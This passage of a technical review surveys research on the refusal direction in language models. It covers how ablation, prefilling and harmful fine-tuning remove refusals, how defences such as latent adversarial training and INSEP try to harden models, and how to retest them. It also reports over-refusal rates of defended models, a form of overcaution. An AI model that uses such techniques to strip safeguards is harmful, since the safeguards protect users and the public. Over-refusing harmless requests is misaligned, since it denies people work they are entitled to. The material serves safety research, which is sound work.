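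Later results mostly confirm this for ordinary chat models. In Mishra and colleagues' test, forcing the first word of the reply got past most of Llama 3 8B's refusals. Labunets's experiments suggest that the openings used in training also influence how many directions refusal occupies. But the same forced word had no effect on an adversarially trained version of Llama 3, so shallow refusal depends on how developers train a model. The opening also doesn't always determine the rest of the reply. One of the edited models Arditi and colleagues studied declined to help and then helped anyway.

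Siu and colleagues computed their refusal directions at the end of the prompt, so refusal also appears inside the model before it writes the first token of its answer. The main visible effect of training can therefore be on the opening words, even though the computation that produces them runs through many layers.

### The refusal direction after further training

Developers usually follow instruction fine-tuning with preference training, which could move or replace the refusal direction. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Preference training on open datasets had made all four less safe. Llama 3.1 8B's rate of harmful responses rose from 15.7% to 21.7%. The researchers found that the data included examples that rewarded complying with unsafe requests.

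They computed a refusal vector from each model before preference training and used it to steer the same model after training, at a range of strengths. If the old vector had stopped working, it could have meant either that the model no longer responded to steering along any single direction or that the direction had moved. To distinguish these cases, they repeated the test with a vector recomputed from the later model, which should work only if the direction had moved.

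In most cases the old and new vectors had fairly similar effects, so the representation of refusal seems to have survived. This held for ordinary preference training and for most of the modified versions tested, including ones that made the models much safer. The models' tendency to refuse had changed a good deal, but the direction that controls refusal still worked. The experiment started from a model that had already been instruction fine-tuned, so it doesn't show whether the direction existed in the base model.

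The exception was a method that steered the model during training. For some examples, Bhalla and colleagues pushed the activations away from refusal while the model learned from the preferred reply, hoping it would compensate by learning to refuse more strongly. It did, and harmful responses in Llama fell to 5.9%. But after this training, steering towards compliance worked less well with either vector. They suspect that the model had learned a way around the edit. The direction remained more usable when they steered on the rejected replies during training instead.

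*Beyond Shallow Alignment* reports that the training objective changes both the circuits behind refusal and how well steering works, which is another reason not to expect the same result in every model. An edit meant to strengthen refusal reduced successful attacks on a Gemma model trained with one objective but failed on the Gemma model trained with ORPO. Steering Llama made its accuracy on general knowledge questions collapse. The paper also treats the difference in means as only an approximation of how a model represents refusal, so an edit may fail because the approximation was poor.

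### The best place to edit may not be the place of storage

The main objection to this work comes from research on how models store facts. In 2023, Hase and colleagues used activation patching to find the layers that seemed to carry a fact, then changed the fact by editing the weights of one layer at a time. How strongly a layer seemed to carry the fact was almost useless for predicting how well an edit there would work. An edit can succeed without changing the place where the model stored the old fact, either by overriding that fact later in the computation or by supplying a new answer through another route.

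The random-neuron experiment in *SafeEvo* illustrates the same problem for refusal. If researchers had tried only those neurons, they might have taken the improved safety as proof that those neurons carried refusal. Singh's vector similarly worked in a later layer than those where moral training had changed the activations most.

Even so, location clearly matters to some extent, because training the refusal circuit worked better than training random neurons, and Siu and colleagues' selected components worked far better than the leftover ones. Hase and colleagues undermine the inference from "an edit works here" to "the behaviour is stored here", but comparisons with other locations give that inference more support. Facts may also be hard to locate. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of these neurons represent something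 related to the fact. If a fact is spread out like this, no single layer will appear to store it, and tracing one layer at a time will be a weak guide to editing.

### Three readings of the evidence

On one reading, post-training adds a thin layer of behaviour over unchanged abilities. The importance of the opening words fits this reading, as does Shone and Dunlap's finding that most of the methods they tested for making models forget hazardous knowledge appear to hide it instead. But base models already refuse some requests, so refusal is not entirely new behaviour added by post-training. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) treat the idea that safety training changes behaviour without fully changing representations as a hypothesis about particular models and interventions, not a settled explanation.

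Another reading is that post-training changes how strongly the model uses features it already has. I find this the most convincing account of where trained-in behaviours come from. It fits the reuse of neurons, the refusal circuits in base models, and the assistant axis that Lu and colleagues traced to pretraining. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) tried to measure how far it goes for a different skill, basing answers on the text provided. Steering a model along a direction it had before preference training raised its score from 0.467 to 0.584, while preference training raised it to 0.759. The share recovered is

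(0.584 − 0.467) / (0.759 − 0.467) = 40%

Random vectors gave no improvement. A prompt scored 0.555, nearly as high as steering, so the gap between prompting and steering is much smaller for this skill than for refusal. The other 60% might come from other existing features or from something training added.

The third reading is that training changes parts throughout the model whose effects happen to converge on something narrow, such as one direction in the residual stream. Siu and colleagues' results suggest this, with 10 or more components writing a direction that a single edit can remove. The low overlap between refusal circuits also fits. This reading is compatible with reweighting, because training could slightly strengthen many existing features that all contribute to the same direction.

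A more direct test would be to copy the weight changes from post-training into the base model a few layers at a time. If copying a handful of layers produced most of the refusals, the change would be local after all. If refusals appeared only gradually as more layers were copied, in any order, that would suggest a distributed change. Ablating the refusal direction at each step would also help show when that single direction starts to control the behaviour.

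## Training a behaviour to withstand edits and testing it again

If refusal is easy to remove because of how developers train it, different training should make it harder to remove. Experiments with different training test both the defences and the explanations for the asymmetry, especially when researchers change only one part of the training.

### Training against a hostile edit

Latent adversarial training makes an activation edit part of training. Each round has two steps:

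1. **Inner search.** With the weights fixed, find the small change to the activations that most weakens the desired behaviour.
2. **Outer update.** With that change in place, adjust the weights so that the model shows the desired behaviour anyway.

Let f be the layers before the edit, g the layers after it, θ the weights, δ the change and y the desired reply to a prompt x. The loss L is low when the model is likely to give that reply. The objective, averaged over prompts, is

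min over θ of [max over δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), y)], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The limit ε keeps the search from damaging the activations so badly that no update could restore the behaviour. The search repeatedly follows the gradient and shrinks δ whenever it exceeds the limit. A targeted version searches for a δ that produces a particular harmful reply ỹ. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) combines the two versions by replacing the loss with L(g(f(x) + δ), y) − L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ).

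*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) introduced the targeted version and combined it with refusal training and a similar attack on the input vectors. On Llama 3 8B, the success rate of suffixes found by gradient search fell from 19.7% to 0.9%, compared with 3.9% after refusal training alone. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. These were strong results for 2024, but all six attacks in the comparison worked through text, so the results don't show whether refusal would survive ablation.

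In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) tested ablation on the original Llama 2 7B, a version given untargeted latent adversarial training at one layer, and a version trained against changes to its input vectors. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model still refused after ablation.

| Model | Original model's direction | Latent-trained model's direction | Its own direction |
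|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.4 | 10.8 | 20.4 |
| Input-vector training | 24.0 | 13.7 | 38.1 |
| Latent adversarial training | 25.8 | 16.9 | 16.9 |

Latent adversarial training seems to help slightly when the edit uses the original direction, but the benefit disappears when it uses the trained model's own direction. Abbas and colleagues conclude that the trained model is more vulnerable than the original, but the confidence intervals for 16.9% and 20.4% overlap, so there may be no real difference.

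Training the model against hostile edits made refusal more concentrated, although the researchers had expected it to spread refusal out. After training, two main components accounted for about 74% of the variation in the difference between harmful and harmless activations, up from 54% in the original model.

### Longer refusals

A simpler approach changes only the refusals in the training data. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models on refusals that give a neutral overview of the topic, then decline, then give an ethical reason. "Abliteration" is a popular name for permanently ablating the refusal direction in the weights. Abu Shairah and colleagues computed new directions for each fine-tuned model and kept the one that removed the most refusals while leaving at least 70% of replies coherent.

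| Model | Ordinary refusals, before → after ablation | Extended refusals, before → after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% → 20.7% | 100% → 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1% → 15.1% | 100% → 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8% → 13.6% | 100% → 96.7% |

The fine-tuning lowered MMLU accuracy by only 0.6 to 1.3 points. Ablation then lowered accuracy more than it had in the original models, with the extended-refusal versions of Llama and the smaller Qwen each losing about 5 more points. This fits the idea that refusal had become more entangled with other abilities.

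However, the study didn't include a comparison model fine-tuned on the same requests with short refusals, so some of the gain may come from additional refusal training of any kind. Timing may also explain the gain. The attack computes its direction from the prompt, but these models decline only after writing an overview, so the direction may not capture a decision the model makes later. The study also didn't measure over-refusal.

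Coalson and Hong's results, discussed next, suggest that the position of the refusal within a reply matters. One of their comparison methods trains a model to refuse after a harmful reply has begun. This method changes only the training text, yet it protected Llama 3 8B from ablation better than latent adversarial training did. Varying how refusals begin, as in Labunets's experiments, is another change to the text that can make ablation less effective.

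### Training spare directions

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, tried to build redundancy directly. In each of ten rounds, they found a direction that controlled refusal, removed it along with all the earlier ones, and trained the model to refuse without them. If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the directions found so far, the edit during training is

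h → h − QQᵀh

They then tested ablating a direction computed as a difference in means and one found by gradients. DeepRefusal trains the model to refuse while the refusal direction is missing at random layers and positions. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B, and its last column shows how many harmless but alarming-sounding requests from XSTest each model answered.

| Training | Harmful answers, difference in means ablated | Harmful answers, gradient direction ablated | XSTest requests answered |
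|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | 93.0% | 98% |
| Latent adversarial training | 51.5% | 23.5% | 60% |
| DeepRefusal | 16.0% | 37.5% | 70% |
| Refusing after a harmful opening | 2.0% | 16.0% | 26% |
| Successive directions | 0.0% | 17.0% | 92% |

Training on successive directions gave the best balance, and general accuracy fell only from 61.2% to 61.0%. The 92% score on XSTest may overstate how well the method works, because its training data included 200 other XSTest requests. Across four models, those trained this way gave harmful answers in 2.5% of cases on average after ablation, compared with 5.5% to 22.4% for the other defences.

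When each round of training removed the earlier directions as well as the newest, ablating all ten together raised Llama's rate of harmful answers only from 0% to 1%. When each round removed only the newest direction, ablating the ten raised the rate to 97%. Both versions learned several directions that could cause refusal, but only the first learned to refuse without them. This is good evidence that the usual weakness to ablation is not inevitable in transformers.

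Still, the single gradient-based direction in the table did more damage than those ten together, so a hardened model can withstand every direction used in its training and still be vulnerable to another. The last five training directions were also barely active on harmful requests, so the model doesn't have ten equally useful safeguards.

### Removing the signal that an attacker measures

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, used training to make harmful and harmless requests less separable along the difference in means itself. Separability here is the squared distance between the two means divided by the sum of the two variances.

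Other terms in the loss preserve the model's original refusals and its answers to harmless requests, and train it to refuse even when its response begins by complying. At each step, the method recomputes the direction and trains on the examples that are easiest to separate.

In Llama 3.2 1B, the AUROC along the difference in means fell from 0.997 to 0.488, about chance. Another linear classifier could still separate harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, so the model's activations still encoded which requests were harmful. Ablating that classifier's direction didn't restore harmful answers, and neither did ablating the difference in means.

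Brugere and colleagues compared seven defences on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, scoring harm from 0 to 1. Difference-in-means ablation gave an average score of 0.46 without a defence, 0.44 after latent adversarial training and 0.08 after INSEP. Latent adversarial training nearly eliminated harm from prefilling, in which the attacker writes the opening of the model's reply. Protection against attacks through text therefore doesn't guarantee protection against ablation, although Coalson and Hong's results for latent adversarial training varied widely, from 51.5% harmful answers on Llama 3 8B to none on Gemma 2 9B.

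Only part of INSEP's benefit comes from hiding the direction. After ablation, Qwen2.5 7B had a harm score of 0.80 with no defence and 0.05 with the full training. Training without the separability term or the targeted choice of examples gave a score of 0.43, so the rest of the training accounted for about half of the improvement.

The defence usually had small side effects. On Qwen2.5 7B, over-refusal rose from 5.1% to 6.4% and MMLU accuracy stayed the same. The worst case was Phi-4, which refused about 22% of harmless requests once defended. Other defences sometimes looked safe because they had made the model unusable. Latent adversarial training brought Llama 3.2 1B's average harm score down to 0.003, but that model refused 86% of harmless requests.

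### Better resistance to prompts alone

Training can make a model much harder to attack with text while leaving an edit effective. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, paired plain harmful requests with disguised versions. They trained each model so that its activations just before the reply were the same for both, minimising

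sum of ‖h(disguised request) − h(plain request)‖²

over every layer and the last few tokens, which the two prompts share. The plain-request activations come from the original model and stay fixed.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against each defended model. The attacker succeeded nearly every time on undefended models but almost never on three of the five defended ones. The defended models refused even when the researchers replaced the models' reasoning with a compliant version. Yet subtracting one direction from their activations restored compliance. This may be because the training teaches a model to treat disguised requests like plain ones, without changing how it refuses plain ones.

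Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, tried to make latent adversarial training cover more kinds of failure. Their inner search optimises several early-layer edits at once to maximise the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the shifts they cause in a later layer. Two shifts of length 1 have a nuclear norm of about 1.41 if they point the same way and 2 if they are perpendicular, so the search favours edits with different effects. The method improved resistance to prompt attacks, but training on a wider range of edits is not yet evidence that a model will resist ablation.

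The same gap exists in work on personality. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) used latent adversarial training to make models disagree with 66 statements such as "I insult people". Qwen3 8B then gave almost no harmful answers to direct requests or five kinds of prompt attack. It refused 66% of harmless requests chosen to look harmful, up from 53% before training, compared with 99% after ordinary latent adversarial training.

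These tests didn't include direction ablation. Training on reversed or shuffled answers could also reduce harmful replies, though it severely damaged other abilities. Low attack success alone therefore doesn't show that the model learned the intended traits. Merzouk and colleagues suggest comparing the direction for disagreement with the refusal direction, which would show whether the training strengthened refusal or created another route to it.

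### Retesting a hardened model

The first thing to check is whether an attack failed only because the direction rotated. Suppose an activation lies entirely along the new refusal direction, whose cosine similarity with the old one is c. Ablating the old direction leaves

1 − c²

of the component along the new one. With c = 0.6, 64% remains, and the model may still refuse even though a fresh direction would disable refusal completely. The experimenter should therefore recompute the direction from the hardened model, using new prompts, and test it on others.

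The old direction still belongs in the test because it removed more refusal from Abbas and colleagues' model with input-vector training than that model's own direction did. The latent-trained model's direction removed even more. Gradient-based directions are also worth including, since Brugere and colleagues did not test INSEP against them. Wollschläger and colleagues confirmed their findings about such directions on two further sets of harmful requests.

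The search for a direction to attack should cover several layers and token positions. Brugere and colleagues trained INSEP to hide the difference at the last prompt token. On Llama 3.2 1B, an attack using a direction from that token gave a harm score of 0.04, but searching over layers and the last five tokens raised the worst score to 0.33. Training on all five positions lowered it to 0.13. Tests should also include attacks that remove several directions, since one of these was the most effective attack on INSEP in four of the eight models.

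Prompt attacks need retesting as well, ideally with a search adapted to the hardened model. Coalson and Hong's Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to 0.5% of ordinary prompt attacks, but to more than 83% of requests when they prefilled the start of its reply. In Brugere and colleagues' tests, ReFAT, another defence that trains a model to refuse without its refusal direction, increased the average harm under prefilling from 0.34 to 0.50. Brugere and colleagues' implementation may not match the original, because Coalson and Hong report that they couldn't reliably reproduce ReFAT's published results.

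Finally, the experimenter should repeat the hardening with different random seeds, and measure coherence, over-refusal and general ability before and after each attack. A person should also read some of the replies, because automatic scorers can disagree about them. One defended model often responded to harmful requests by claiming not to understand them, which a phrase list counted as compliance and a judge model counted as refusal.

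### What someone with the weights can still do

A model that resists ablation can still be trained to stop refusing. Brugere and colleagues tested brief harmful fine-tuning on Llama 3.2 1B. All seven defended models ended with harm scores within 0.07 of the undefended model fine-tuned in the same way, and four scored slightly worse. INSEP's harm score was 0.72 after fine-tuning, compared with 0.15 under the most effective direction-removal attack. The test covered only one small model, but the defences train a model to refuse under particular edits, which gives no general reason to expect refusal to survive new training.

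Timing also favours the attacker, because a developer hardens a model once, before release, while anyone who downloads it can keep trying new directions and further training. Brugere and colleagues say that their method makes attacks harder but not impossible. Run-time safeguards such as capping offer no more certainty, because whoever runs the weights can leave the safeguards out.

Hardening is more useful when the developer keeps the weights and users can only send prompts, provided it improves resistance to those prompts. For an open model, hardening can make the easiest edits fail. But if the developer has already released an unhardened version with similar abilities, an attacker can use that instead.
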